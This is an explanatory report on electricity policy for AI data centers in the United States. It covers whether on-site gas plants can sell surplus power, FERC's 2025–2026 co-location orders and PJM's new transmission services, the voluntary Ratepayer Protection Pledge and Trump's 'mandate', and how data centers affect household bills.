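Some companies will be able to sell leftover power, but Trump's promise that "anything they have left over, they'll sell it into the grid" doesn't hold for many of the plants. To sell power, the owner needs a grid connection that can carry it out of the site, and usually federal approval to sell at wholesale. An islanded plant, which runs separately from the grid, has no such connection. Even at a connected plant, most of the spare capacity is there to cover breakdowns.

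Federal regulators have spent much more time on power flowing from the grid to data centers. A company that runs a data center on its own plant may still want the grid as backup, and since early 2025 FERC has been working out what the company should pay for that.

### What a sale requires

A data center's ordinary grid connection only lets it draw power. The owner needs separate approval to send power from a generator into the grid, because the extra power can overload lines and equipment elsewhere on the network. The owner applies to the grid operator, which studies the plant together with other proposed plants. The owner then pays for any upgrades identified in the study and signs a connection agreement.

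Applications can fail early in the study. Oklo, a reactor developer, submitted a 750 MW project to PJM on April 27, 2026. PJM found six deficiencies in the paperwork in May and five more possible ones in June, then removed the project from the study in August. FERC denied Oklo's complaint in September, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*.

PJM has some quicker routes. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* that PJM will consider up to 10 requests a year for two years from plants of at least 250 MW that can start within three years. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) also required PJM to explain how a plant serving a data center can apply to send out less than its full output. A 1,300 MW plant that keeps 1,000 MW for its own computers could apply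 for 300 MW, which should require fewer upgrades. It might also start on a provisional connection before the upgrades are finished, or use the idle part of another plant's connection.

The owner also normally needs approval from FERC to sell the power, because a sale to a utility or into a regional market is a wholesale sale. To get approval, the owner must show that it lacks the power to control prices. Google got this approval in 2010. A company that makes such sales is a "public utility" under the Federal Power Act, so Trump's comparison with a utility is accurate in this narrow sense, though the company still has no duty to serve households. In most of Texas, state rules apply instead.

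A company in PJM can't sell electricity to others and also use it to reduce its data center's own grid charges. This is because, under the definition quoted in FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), power that a plant sells to others in a given hour is not behind-the-meter generation in that hour. FERC (2026) explained in a May order that a site that can both cut its demand and send out power has to register the outgoing part separately.

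An islanded plant would have to go through the same process before it could sell power to the grid. Connecting to the grid might also end its exemption from the Acid Rain Program.

### How much power would be left over

The 1 GW campus in the earlier example has 26 turbines of 50 MW each, or 1,300 MW in total. If each turbine is out of service 5% of the time, about 1,235 MW is available on average, which leaves 235 MW to sell after the campus uses 1,000 MW. The private gas plants running in October 2026 had a total capacity of 4.9 GW. If they all had the same share left over and could sell it, the surplus would average about 0.9 GW, less than 0.2% of American electricity.

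When a turbine fails, the computers need the spare's output immediately, so the owner could not safely sell spares as capacity, which is a commitment to be available when the grid is short. The owner could still sell their energy from hour to hour. A spare that is already running to sell power can take over faster than one that has to start, but running it wears out the machine and uses up operating hours if the plant's air permit limits them.

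Many of these turbines would also have difficulty competing on price. With gas at $4 per MMBtu, a simple-cycle turbine burns about $38 of fuel per megawatt-hour, while a combined-cycle plant on the grid burns about $26. The owner would make money mainly when demand is high enough that the grid also runs its less efficient plants. That often happens on hot afternoons, when gas turbines produce less and the data center needs the most cooling.

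Most companies with reliably spare electricity would rather install more computers than sell the power, because computing brings in far more than the price of electricity. Thomas estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $1,100 to $1,400 per megawatt-hour. Much of that revenue has to pay for chips, but the gap is large enough to make computing the better use.

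Some plants could have much more power to sell for a few years. A company may finish its power plant before it has filled its data center with computers. A plant built to serve a site until its grid connection arrives may be needed only as backup afterwards. Crusoe's turbines in Abilene and Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso could end up in this position. Trump's claim is most plausible for plants like these, if their owners get approval to send power to the grid.

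### The Energy Secretary's directive and the December order

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. His proposal covered customers of 20 MW or more, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. Grid operators would study data centers at the same time as power plants, and new customers would pay the full cost of the network upgrades they required.

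Wright argued that FERC had authority over these connections when a customer plugged directly into interstate transmission lines. FERC had historically avoided claiming that authority, and state regulators opposed the change. Nearly 175 organizations and other interested parties sent more than 3,500 pages of comments.

FERC was already dealing with a narrower problem in PJM. In February 2025, it began examining whether PJM's rules were adequate for co-located loads, which take power over a direct wire from a grid-connected plant. PJM had no clear rules for them, so transmission companies treated similar projects differently. On December 18, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for these loads.

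Under the December order, the owner of the power plant has to name a customer that will take transmission service for the data center. According to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025), an owner that won't do this must disconnect the plant from PJM and serve the data center isolated from the grid.

Until then, PJM's main option was network service, which covers a customer's full demand. FERC thought this was wasteful for a data center that could limit what it took from the grid, because PJM might have to build lines that the data center would never use. It told PJM to add three services. FERC noted in its fact sheet on the order that it did not decide who has authority over physically connecting retail customers in these arrangements.

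### PJM's three new services

FERC settled many of the details on June 18, 2026, when it ruled on requests to reconsider the December order. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) reported that FERC upheld most of its earlier findings but opened the new services to customers with behind-the-meter plants as well as to co-located loads.

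**Interim non-firm service** is for a customer that wants full network service but is waiting for upgrades. PJM supplies power when it has room on the lines and can cut the customer off when it doesn't. Once the upgrades are finished, the customer moves automatically to full service.

**Firm contract demand** gives the customer a fixed number of megawatts with the same priority as ordinary firm service. The minimum term is one year, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. The customer pays for the full reservation even if it uses less, and may not draw more. PJM arranges generating capacity only for the reserved amount, according to Foley & Lardner.

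**Non-firm contract demand** lets the customer reserve power that PJM may cut before it cuts power to firm customers. The transmission companies wanted the option to charge as much for it as for the firm version, but FERC told them to offer a lower maximum price or discounts.

PJM proposed starting all three services on June 1, 2029, because it first needs to change its software and fit the services into its capacity auctions. FERC called the problem urgent and told PJM to explain whether any of the services could start sooner.

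### A 1,000 MW data center with a 900 MW plant

Suppose a data center in PJM draws a steady 1,000 MW and has a 900 MW gas plant on site. It normally needs 100 MW from the grid. If the plant stops, the data center needs another 900 MW, and it is difficult to say where that power would come from.

| Service | Normal day | If the whole plant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full network service for 1,000 MW | Grid supplies 100 MW | Grid supplies all 1,000 MW |
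| Interim non-firm service | Grid supplies 100 MW if it has room | Grid supplies up to 1,000 MW if it has room |
| 100 MW firm contract demand | Grid supplies 100 MW | Data center must cut its grid use to 100 MW |
| 100 MW firm and 900 MW non-firm contract demand | Grid supplies 100 MW | Grid supplies 1,000 MW if it has room, otherwise 100 MW |

Full network service gives the best protection, but the company pays transmission charges on 1,000 MW while usually taking only 100 MW from the grid. It may also wait years for lines that can carry the full amount. Interim service lets the data center open during the wait, but PJM could cut off the 100 MW when the grid is strained, and the data center would then have to run on its own 900 MW.

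Reserving 100 MW of firm contract demand costs roughly a tenth as much in transmission charges, because FERC told the transmission companies to base the price on the network rate. But the data center bears the risk that the plant suddenly shuts down, in which case automatic equipment has to disconnect 900 MW of computers or switch them to batteries and diesel generators within moments. A company running a long training job might accept this and restart from its last saved copy, but one answering customers' requests would need another site to take over.

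Adding 900 MW of non-firm service might let the company keep everything running. It could book that service in advance for planned maintenance in a mild month. For a sudden failure, it would need to have reserved the service already, and PJM might still have no room at the time.

A plant with many small generators usually doesn't fail all at once. If the 900 MW comes from eighteen 50 MW turbines, one breakdown raises the need for grid power from 100 to 150 MW. A company that reserved 200 MW of firm service could lose two turbines without shutting down any computers. Paying for another 100 MW of grid service may be cheaper than buying two more turbines, which would also take years to arrive.

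The data center in this example has no surplus to sell at full load, because its plant is smaller than its demand. If the computers drew only 500 MW, 400 MW would be left over. The owner could sell that power only if it had approval to send it to the grid.

#### The 50 MW netting limit

PJM's old rules let customers with their own generators subtract their output from their demand, a practice called netting. The data center in the example would have paid for 100 MW of network service while relying on the grid to cover all 1,000 MW if the plant failed.

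FERC's June order limits netting to 50 MW of demand at one location, so the company would pay for 950 MW if it stayed on network service. It can still pay for only 100 MW by choosing firm contract demand, but it then gives up the right to draw the other 900 MW from the grid.

Plants with a contract in place by December 18, 2025, can keep the old rules until the contract ends. Fuel and maintenance contracts may count, so some projects that had barely begun could qualify. FERC also exempted factories that stop work whenever their generator stops, such as those that need its steam. A data center would rarely meet that test, because its computers can run on grid power.

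#### Penalties for taking too much

A company that promises to limit its grid use could be tempted to break the promise when its plant fails, since shutting down the computers is expensive. FERC doesn't think fines alone will prevent this, so customers must install equipment that keeps their use within the reserved amount. PJM and the transmission companies must approve the equipment. Any automatic protection scheme must have a complete duplicate in case the first one fails.

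A customer that exceeds its limit also pays a fine, at twice the price of firm contract demand. Exceeding the limit for a single five-minute interval counts as a violation for the whole hour, and repeated violations raise the penalty. If the 1,000 MW data center kept running on the grid with only 100 MW reserved, it would be 900 MW over its limit. The fines go to PJM's other transmission customers.

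PJM had proposed ending a customer's service after one failure to follow an order to cut its demand, but FERC decided on two failures. The first malfunction of the control equipment can still lead to a suspension of up to 120 days. A customer that loses the new services can apply for full network service but may have to wait for upgrades.

Customers also can't switch freely between reliable, or firm, service and cheaper non-firm service. A customer with firm contract demand must give 42 months' notice to end it and can't move to non-firm contract demand for five years. PJM buys capacity years ahead, so it may already have bought power plants' commitments on that customer's behalf.

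### The arguments over co-location

The main arguments for co-location are speed and cost. Delays in ordinary grid connections seem to be a major reason companies choose it, according to National Law Review's account of the December order. Putting the plant beside the data center can also reduce the number of new lines needed, a point Wright made in his directive and FERC cited in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). In the example, the grid has to deliver 100 MW reliably instead of 1,000. A new plant that can send power to the grid may also help other customers during a shortage.

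These savings depend on the data center staying within its limit. A company that relies on the grid when its own plant fails needs almost the same lines and power plants as a company with no plant. During a winter storm in December 2022, about a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was out of service, most of it gas-fired. Private gas plants could fail in the same cold weather, when PJM is already short of power for its other customers.

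A connected data center benefits from the grid even if it never draws power from it, because the machines on the grid help keep its voltage and frequency steady. FERC therefore requires connected data centers to pay for two services based on their full demand. One makes constant small adjustments to keep supply and demand equal, and the other keeps certain plants ready to restart the system after a blackout. The 1,000 MW data center would pay for both on all 1,000 MW, whichever transmission service it chose.

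In December, FERC commissioner Judy Chang called for a minimum charge to cover large customers' reliance on the transmission system, according to Mondaq's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order on Data Center Co-Location in PJM Region*. FERC decided in June that it didn't have enough evidence to justify an extra charge for customers that reserve little or no transmission service. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) reported that Chang agreed to wait for experience with the new services but still worried that other customers would have to pay the difference. Her concern seems reasonable, since a customer can reserve zero megawatts and stay connected.

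Another objection to co-location with an existing plant is that it adds no supply in a region already short of capacity. PJM's auction for 2027 and 2028 fell 6,600 MW short of the capacity needed for reliability.

In November 2024, FERC rejected a change to the Susquehanna plant's connection agreement that would have let its direct supply to Amazon grow from 300 to 480 MW. In June 2025, Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, agreed to switch to delivery over the grid.

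Under the December order, an existing plant can't withdraw its capacity from the grid until any transmission upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and its owner has to pay for the upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. This protects the network but doesn't replace the electricity the plant stops supplying to the grid. The data center would use just as much power if it bought it through the grid, though, so the region's total supply depends more on whether anyone builds a new plant than on whether the data center connects directly to an existing one.

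### Orders to six grid operators

On the same day as the June ruling on PJM, FERC extended much of this approach to the six regional grid operators it regulates. It ordered each one to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose better ones within 60 days, though operators can ask for up to 90 more. The orders don't cover ERCOT or the parts of the Southeast and West that have no regional operator.

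FERC suggested defining a large load as a new site of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts. It wanted studies of these customers to take at most 60 to 90 days. The customers would have to put up money to support a minimum contribution to transmission costs, so that others don't pay for upgrades to serve a data center that never opens. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM didn't address how to divide the cost of network upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

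Some of the proposed shortcuts would leave companies with no leftover power to sell. FERC asked for faster studies of power plants that serve a data center on the same site or no more than two substations away. It also asked for a simpler type of connection for owners that agree to match their plant's output to the data center's expected demand each hour, but these owners couldn't send surplus power to the market.

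FERC also asked for advice on whether plants serving co-located or nearby data centers should take part in the regional power markets. Trump had told Kudlow four months earlier that companies would sell their leftover power, but the commission was still deciding the rules for those sales.

FERC didn't adopt the national rule Wright had proposed. It declined to claim new authority over large customers' connections and relied on its existing power over transmission service. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the orders stopped short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash." White & Case pointed to possible legal weaknesses, including that FERC relied heavily on comments about a national proposal when it found fault with each region's rules.

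### FERC's rejection of PJM's plan

PJM's next proposal, submitted to FERC for approval on August 13, 2026, addressed a shortage of power plants rather than lines. Data centers could connect without bringing new generating capacity if they agreed to cut their demand or switch to on-site backup when supplies ran low, as set out in PJM's *Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026). PJM would call for these cuts before turning to customers it already pays to reduce demand ahead of an emergency, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

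A data center could avoid the cuts by bringing enough capacity of its own. PJM (2026) linked this option to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the voluntary promise that technology companies first signed in March to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers. PJM would have reduced the credit for new capacity to allow for outages. If it had credited a 900 MW plant with, for example, 80% of its capacity, the plant would have covered 720 MW, leaving 280 MW of a 1,000 MW data center open to cuts.

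PJM had dropped a similar plan the year before, partly because states decide which customers can connect to the utilities they regulate. The new version made states and utilities mostly responsible for carrying out the cuts. Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council told Canary Media that PJM had ended up "not too far off from where they started."

Despite the change, FERC rejected the interim service and the "bring your own" capacity rules on October 9, though it accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry to track such loads. According to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026), FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and might discriminate unfairly between customers. The decision left the question of cutting off data centers during shortages largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut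 Power To Data Centers* (2026).

The October decision didn't cancel the three transmission services that FERC had ordered earlier. PJM can still cut power to a data center that has chosen non-firm service. But it can't use the rejected plan to impose power cuts on a new data center just because the company hasn't brought its own power plant.

### The November filings

On November 16, 2026, grid operators filed their answers to the June orders. PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, capacity brought by customers, and clearer information about costs (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, described the five operators' proposals as sweeping.

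PJM had outlined its yearlong process in August in *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework*, a presentation by its director of interconnection planning, Donnie Bielak (2026). For the first three months, PJM would run three to five rounds of quick computer studies. After each round, developers would see the estimated cost of their upgrades and decide whether to continue. Those who continued would have to put more money at risk each time, until they had covered the full estimate. PJM would then spend eight months on detailed engineering studies and a month on final agreements.

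This could discourage speculative requests, because a developer with no customer would have to risk a lot of money early on. It would also help a company that wanted to use the grid as backup and sell its surplus, since PJM would study the power it draws and the power it supplies at the same time. But a year is at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind for studying large customers. Under the June orders, other parties have 30 days, until mid-December, to comment on the filings.

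## Has the permission become an obligation?

No federal law or rule requires a data center company to build its own power plant, although Trump now describes such a requirement. In February 2026 he told Kudlow he was "letting" companies build their own plants. In October he wrote that large new data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity." The main document behind this change in wording is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is voluntary and which a company can keep without owning a power plant.

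### The State of the Union address

On February 24, two weeks after the Fox Business interview, Trump told Congress that the major technology companies "have the obligation to provide for their own power needs" and, in the same sentence, that they "can build their own power plants" (Plumer, 2026, *As Electric Bills Rise, Trump Says Tech Companies Should Pay More*). Business News Orange County reported this as a mandate, but the obligation was to find the power, and building a plant was one permitted way to do it.

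Trump's reason had changed too. He had told Kudlow that the grid could not grow fast enough for AI. Now he said companies should supply their own power "so no one's prices will go up," and he called the arrangement a "ratepayer protection pledge." A ratepayer is a household or business that pays a utility's regulated rates. Trump was still negotiating with the companies and gave few details. Experts told Plumer that such promises could be hard to verify or enforce.

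### The five commitments

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* on March 4, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. The pledge has five commitments.

| Commitment | What the company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
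| New power supply | To "build, bring, or buy" the new generation and electricity it needs, and pay the full cost | Who owns the plant, where it is and when it must start |
| Grid upgrades | To pay for all new power delivery infrastructure its data centers require | How to decide which upgrades a data center caused |
| Payment for unused power | To negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not it uses the electricity | The rates, which depend on talks with utilities and states |
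| Local jobs | To hire locally and set up training programs | The number of jobs and the amount of money |
| Help in emergencies | To work with grid operators and offer its backup generators during shortages | How often, since the promise applies "whenever possible" |

Only the first commitment concerns power plants. It lets companies pay for power "by building, or buying from, new or otherwise additive power plants." Microsoft can therefore keep the promise by buying electricity from the plant Chevron is building in West Texas. A company could also meet the commitment by staying on the grid and paying its utility to add a plant, though it would then be doing none of what Trump described to Kudlow.

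The pledge doesn't define "additive." A closed plant that reopens for a data center would presumably count, since its electricity was not available before. Meta's deals for 2.1 GW from existing nuclear plants are harder to classify. They add to supply if the plants would otherwise have closed, or if Meta's money pays to increase their output. Someone would have to check what the owners would have done without Meta, and the pledge doesn't assign anyone to do so.

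There is no deadline either. Suppose a 1 GW data center opens in 2028 and its owner signs a contract for a new plant that will start in 2032. The owner has bought new supply, but for four years the data center draws on plants that other customers also need.

The pledge also doesn't require the new plant to run when the data center needs it. About 4 GW of solar panels, producing a quarter of their maximum output on average, would generate as much electricity in a year as a 1 GW data center uses. Other plants would still have to supply the full gigawatt at night. The pledge doesn't make clear whether a contract for that solar power would satisfy it.

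The third commitment matters more in practice than its wording suggests. A utility may need decades to recover the cost of a plant it built for one data center. If the company pays only for the electricity it uses and then closes the site early, the utility will try to recover the rest from its other customers. A contract that requires the company to pay whether or not it uses the electricity makes the company bear that risk instead.

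Trump often mentions surplus power, but the pledge asks for it only "where possible." It says nothing about giving electricity away.

### What the proclamation does in law

Trump also issued the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* on March 4. Its only two operative paragraphs declare that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States" and record that seven companies had accepted the terms.

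A proclamation can have legal effect when Congress has given the president the relevant power, such as the power to create national monuments on federal land. This one refers to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but names no particular statute. It sets no penalty or reporting duty, puts no regulator in charge, and doesn't instruct any federal agency to act.

The strongest promise is in the introduction, where the companies "guarantee" that their data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. But the proclamation gives households no way to claim under this guarantee, and it doesn't explain how to separate a data center's effect on a bill from the effect of fuel prices or storm repairs.

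The pledge is a public promise, and a company that breaks it violates a legal duty only if it has also signed a contract with a utility or is subject to a rate that state regulators have approved. The third commitment calls for companies to negotiate such contracts and rates, so the pledge could lead to binding obligations with individual utilities.

### The July expansion

On July 23, Trump added governors, utilities and data center developers to the pledge at an event at the Environmental Protection Agency. The White House said 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, including 55 utilities and 27 developers (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*). The utilities include NextEra Energy, Duke Energy, American Electric Power, Southern Company and Pacific Gas & Electric, and the developers include Equinix, Digital Realty and Prologis.

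All 23 governors are Republicans. Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them.

Counts of the pledge's additional participants differ slightly. The White House announcement, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*, gives "more than 200," as does *Trump administration touts more support for reducing datacenter power costs* (Pineda, 2026). Guillén wrote "almost 200," and *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge* (Merino, 2026) gives nearly 200. The 187 companies and 23 governors total 210, so the lower figures may leave out the governors. Guillén also published before the event, when the list may have been shorter.

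The new signers' promises are less clear. EPA (2026) said the expansion extends the pledge's obligations to "the full chain of parties" that affect a family's bill, but its announcement repeats the same five commitments, which are written for companies that run data centers. A governor doesn't buy electricity for a data center and usually can't set a utility's rates, but can press the state commission that does. Axios reported that by August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who signed in July, had told the state's regulators to charge data centers for all the electrical infrastructure they need.

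#### The claim of 80% coverage

The administration says the pledge now covers 80% of all power delivered to American homes and businesses and protects 263 million people "when a data center is built nearby." Neither the White House nor the EPA explained how it calculated these figures.

The figures probably describe the places where the signers operate. The 263 million people are roughly three-quarters of the population, close to the 80% share of power. The 23 states whose governors signed have less than half the population, so the 263 million must also include customers of utilities elsewhere, such as Pacific Gas & Electric in California.

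On that reading, 80% is the share of electricity delivered in areas where a utility or governor has signed. It is not the share of data centers' electricity that comes from their own plants, nor does it mean that 80% of customers have a new legal protection. A developer that hasn't signed can still build in a covered area.

The White House's own examples show that the pledge depends little on private plants. It listed arrangements in seven states as evidence that the pledge was working. Six involve utilities, including DTE Energy's agreements with Google and Oracle in Michigan and Entergy's agreement with Meta in Louisiana. Only the Texas example, a 900 MW Crusoe campus in Abilene, relies on the company's own gas plant and batteries.

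### "Mandated by me"

Trump used his strongest wording in an October 21 post on Truth Social, where he wrote that he had mandated that new and large data centers generate their own power and give or sell any surplus to the local community or the grid. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot* quotes the post at length. The post then says "therefore there is electric price increase," apparently missing the word "no," because Trump went on to predict a possible "substantial decrease."

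This rule is stricter than the pledge. A company that buys power from someone else's new plant keeps the pledge but doesn't "make" its own electricity. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) noted this difference on the day of the post. Trump didn't say how large a data center must be for the rule to apply, or what happens to a company that ignores it.

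If the mandate is read literally, OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio, which Trump's administration supports, would not fully comply at first, because it is due to start out largely on the existing grid. An off-grid plant couldn't fully comply either, because it has no way to send its excess power to anyone.

#### The proposed dividend

In the same post, Trump suggested that companies pay a "dividend" to the community, individual residents, or both. He said he had seen very unpopular data centers become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck." He had already raised the idea in late September, along with bonuses for teachers, according to IANS's *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres* (2026).

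Trump presented the dividend as advice for companies that "want to make their Data Centers popular," not as a requirement. EconoTimes reported that he gave no amount, eligibility rules, funding method or timetable, and didn't name a project where such a deal had worked. The pledge doesn't mention payments to residents.

How much the dividend mattered to residents would depend on those details. By Thomas's lower estimate, a 1 GW data center can bring in $10 billion a year. If a company paid out 1% of that, residents would share $100 million, which is $2,000 each in a county of 50,000 people but $100 each in a metropolitan area of a million. Someone would also have to decide whether a family living beside the turbines gets more than one living twenty miles away.

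Some companies were receptive. Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer of Nebius, said it was "not crazy to consider something like that," though he argued that data centers already pay communities through taxes and investment in education and jobs (Almazora, 2026, *Trump urges data centers to pay communities a 'dividend' for support*). Amazon and Meta had recently promised to invest at least $1 billion each in the communities that host their data centers (Quasim, 2026, *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers*). An investment chosen by the company differs from a check to each resident, but it could fit Trump's very loose description.

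### Public opposition and the midterms

The politics of data centers changed quickly during 2026. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 10,000 adults between July 20 and August 9 and compared the answers with those from January.

| Share of adults who say data centers are mostly bad for | January 2026 | July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
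| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |

Almazora reported that only 4% thought the effect was mostly good in each of these areas. Sixty percent would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, as would 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. Opinion also moved sharply in rural areas, where companies plan most new projects. The answers measure beliefs about energy costs and don't show that data centers raised anyone's bill.

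In March, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their local area, while 54% opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Quasim. Opponents of data centers cited noise and water shortages among their reasons, which a private power plant does not solve. Near Southaven, where xAI runs its turbines, residents said the constant mechanical noise made it hard to sleep.

State officials in both parties responded. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt in July to large new data centers, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed restrictions. Abbott, a Republican, said data center companies had "dug their own grave" by failing to win local support. Axios reported that candidates from both parties backed pauses in construction.

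Trump at first defended the industry with few qualifications. In August he wrote that communities should oppose data centers only if they wanted to stay "backwards and poor." Other Republicans were already looking for a more defensible position. Vice President JD Vance talked about data centers putting power back into the grid, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune said companies should take care of their own power everywhere and shouldn't build where residents don't want them. Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, interpreted the October post as Trump finally accepting his party's position less than two weeks before the election.

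That plausibly explains the timing, but Trump had been telling companies to build their own plants since January 2025, long before this backlash. The election explains the word "mandated" and the dividend better than it explains the idea itself.

### What had followed by December

No executive order, agency rule or bill appears to have put the October mandate into effect by early December 2026. Trump can't impose this requirement alone, for the same reasons that companies didn't need his permission.

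The bill closest to the pledge is the Ratepayer Protection Act, led by Representatives Gabe Evans (R-Colorado) and Kathy Castor (D-Florida). A House committee approved it unanimously, although the data center industry opposed late changes, according to Davidson (2026), in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*. The House passed it in September, 417 to 3.

The bill stalled in the Senate on September 30. Supporters needed 60 votes to bring it up for debate and got 57, including four from Democrats, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Thune accused the Democrats of denying Republicans a win in an election year. Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make the companies pay "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim."

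The bill would not have turned the pledge into a duty for companies. It would have told states to consider federal standards for charging data centers for grid upgrades, with one year to begin and two to finish. A state could then decide to change nothing. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" changes that states were already making (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Senator Hawley's GRID Act, which would require data centers to get all their power from off-grid sources, is much closer to what Trump said he had mandated, but Congress hasn't passed it.

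The permitting law Trump signed on December 3 may let states require grid-connected data centers to secure new power supplies, as the fall version Harder described would have done. Each state would still decide whether to impose that requirement, and a data center could secure a supply without generating the power itself.

Twelve days before Trump's post, federal regulators at FERC rejected the PJM plan that would have given companies a concrete reason to bring new power, Howland reported. FERC has yet to decide on the grid operators' November proposals, some of which include rules for customers that bring their own capacity, according to Howland.

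Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Schumer's remarks suggest they may try to make payment mandatory, though Trump could veto the bill.

### Is a voluntary pledge worth having?

The best argument for the pledge is that it was quick. Seven of the largest companies signed it eight days after the State of the Union address, without a new statute. The Ratepayer Protection Act faced almost no opposition in the House but still hadn't become law by the end of September. States would have had up to two more years to complete their reviews.

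A written promise can also be useful to a regulator that does have legal power. If a company that signed the pledge asks a state commission to spread the cost of a new substation over all customers, the commission can cite the company's promise to pay for it. The company would then have to explain publicly why it had changed its mind, though the pledge wouldn't decide the case. The utilities' signatures may help in the same way, since utilities propose many of the rates that commissions review.

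The White House argues that seven agreements show the pledge is already producing results. Those agreements may contain enforceable terms, but the announcement doesn't show that the pledge caused them. Utilities and data center companies have their own reasons to settle who pays for a new power plant, and many states were already requiring them to do so.

Critics object mainly that nobody can enforce the pledge. Environmentalists and other opponents told Guillén that it was closer to a photo opportunity, meant to distract from high fuel prices caused by the Iran war. The pledge is also hard to verify, because an outsider would need to see the contracts, which companies often keep confidential, and then judge whether a plant would have been built without the data center. Public reports on each company's demand and the new supply it had paid for would make this much easier, but the pledge doesn't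 require them.

Some evidence suggests that companies also resist binding versions of the same promise. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that technology companies were signing the pledge while opposing state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises." The industry opposed a California bill meant to protect customers from price increases caused by data centers. A company could accept the bill's goal and still object to its terms. But the third commitment promises cooperation with state governments on rates, so a signer that fights such a law should be able to name the terms it would accept.

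The administration itself has complained about the limits of an unenforceable agreement. It signed a statement of principles on electricity supply with all 13 governors in the region served by the grid operator PJM. In July, a White House spokeswoman said PJM had failed to carry out the principles and urged it to do so "before it is too late."

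## Does private power keep household electricity bills down?

Private power can stop a data center from adding some costs to household electricity bills, but it is unlikely to bring the lower bills Trump has promised. A data center that stays off the grid needs no new utility lines and doesn't add to demand on the region's power plants. But it pays nothing toward the existing grid, and its gas plant competes with utilities for fuel, turbines and workers.

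Data centers have clearly raised costs in PJM, where the independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion in charges over four auctions to them. Nationwide, researchers have not yet found a clear link between data centers and higher rates.

### What a household pays for

A household's bill covers three main costs. Energy is the electricity itself, and its price depends largely on fuel. Capacity is what power plant owners are paid for committing to have their plants available when demand is highest. The network is the lines, substations and transformers that deliver the power. Energy, capacity and long-distance transmission make up most of the wholesale cost, which is only part of a retail bill (PJM, 2026). Much of the rest pays for local lines.

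Only some regions buy capacity separately. Elsewhere, the local utility usually owns power plants, and state regulators let it recover the plants' cost through its rates.

A data center can raise or lower each of these costs. It raises the price of energy if the grid has to run costlier plants to serve it, but it can lower the price by paying for new plants that are cheap to run. It raises the price of capacity by adding to peak demand, unless it brings enough capacity of its own or cuts its use when demand peaks. Its effect on network charges depends on whether it pays more than it costs to connect.

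### An example: a $1 billion network

Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year and delivers 20 TWh. That averages 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills. A new data center then needs 5 TWh a year. The table assumes all customers pay the same price per kWh. The last column is for a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year, close to the American average.

| What the data center does | Yearly network cost | Electricity delivered | Price per kWh | Change in household's yearly bill |
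|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins and adds $100 million of cost | $1.1 billion | 25 TWh | 4.4 cents | $60 lower |
| Joins and adds $400 million of cost | $1.4 billion | 25 TWh | 5.6 cents | $60 higher |
| Stays off the grid | $1.0 billion | 20 TWh | 5.0 cents | None |

At 5 cents per kWh, the data center would pay $250 million, so that is the break-even point for the cost of serving it. The cost might be lower in a town where a factory has closed and left spare capacity on the lines. It is more likely to be higher where the lines are already full.

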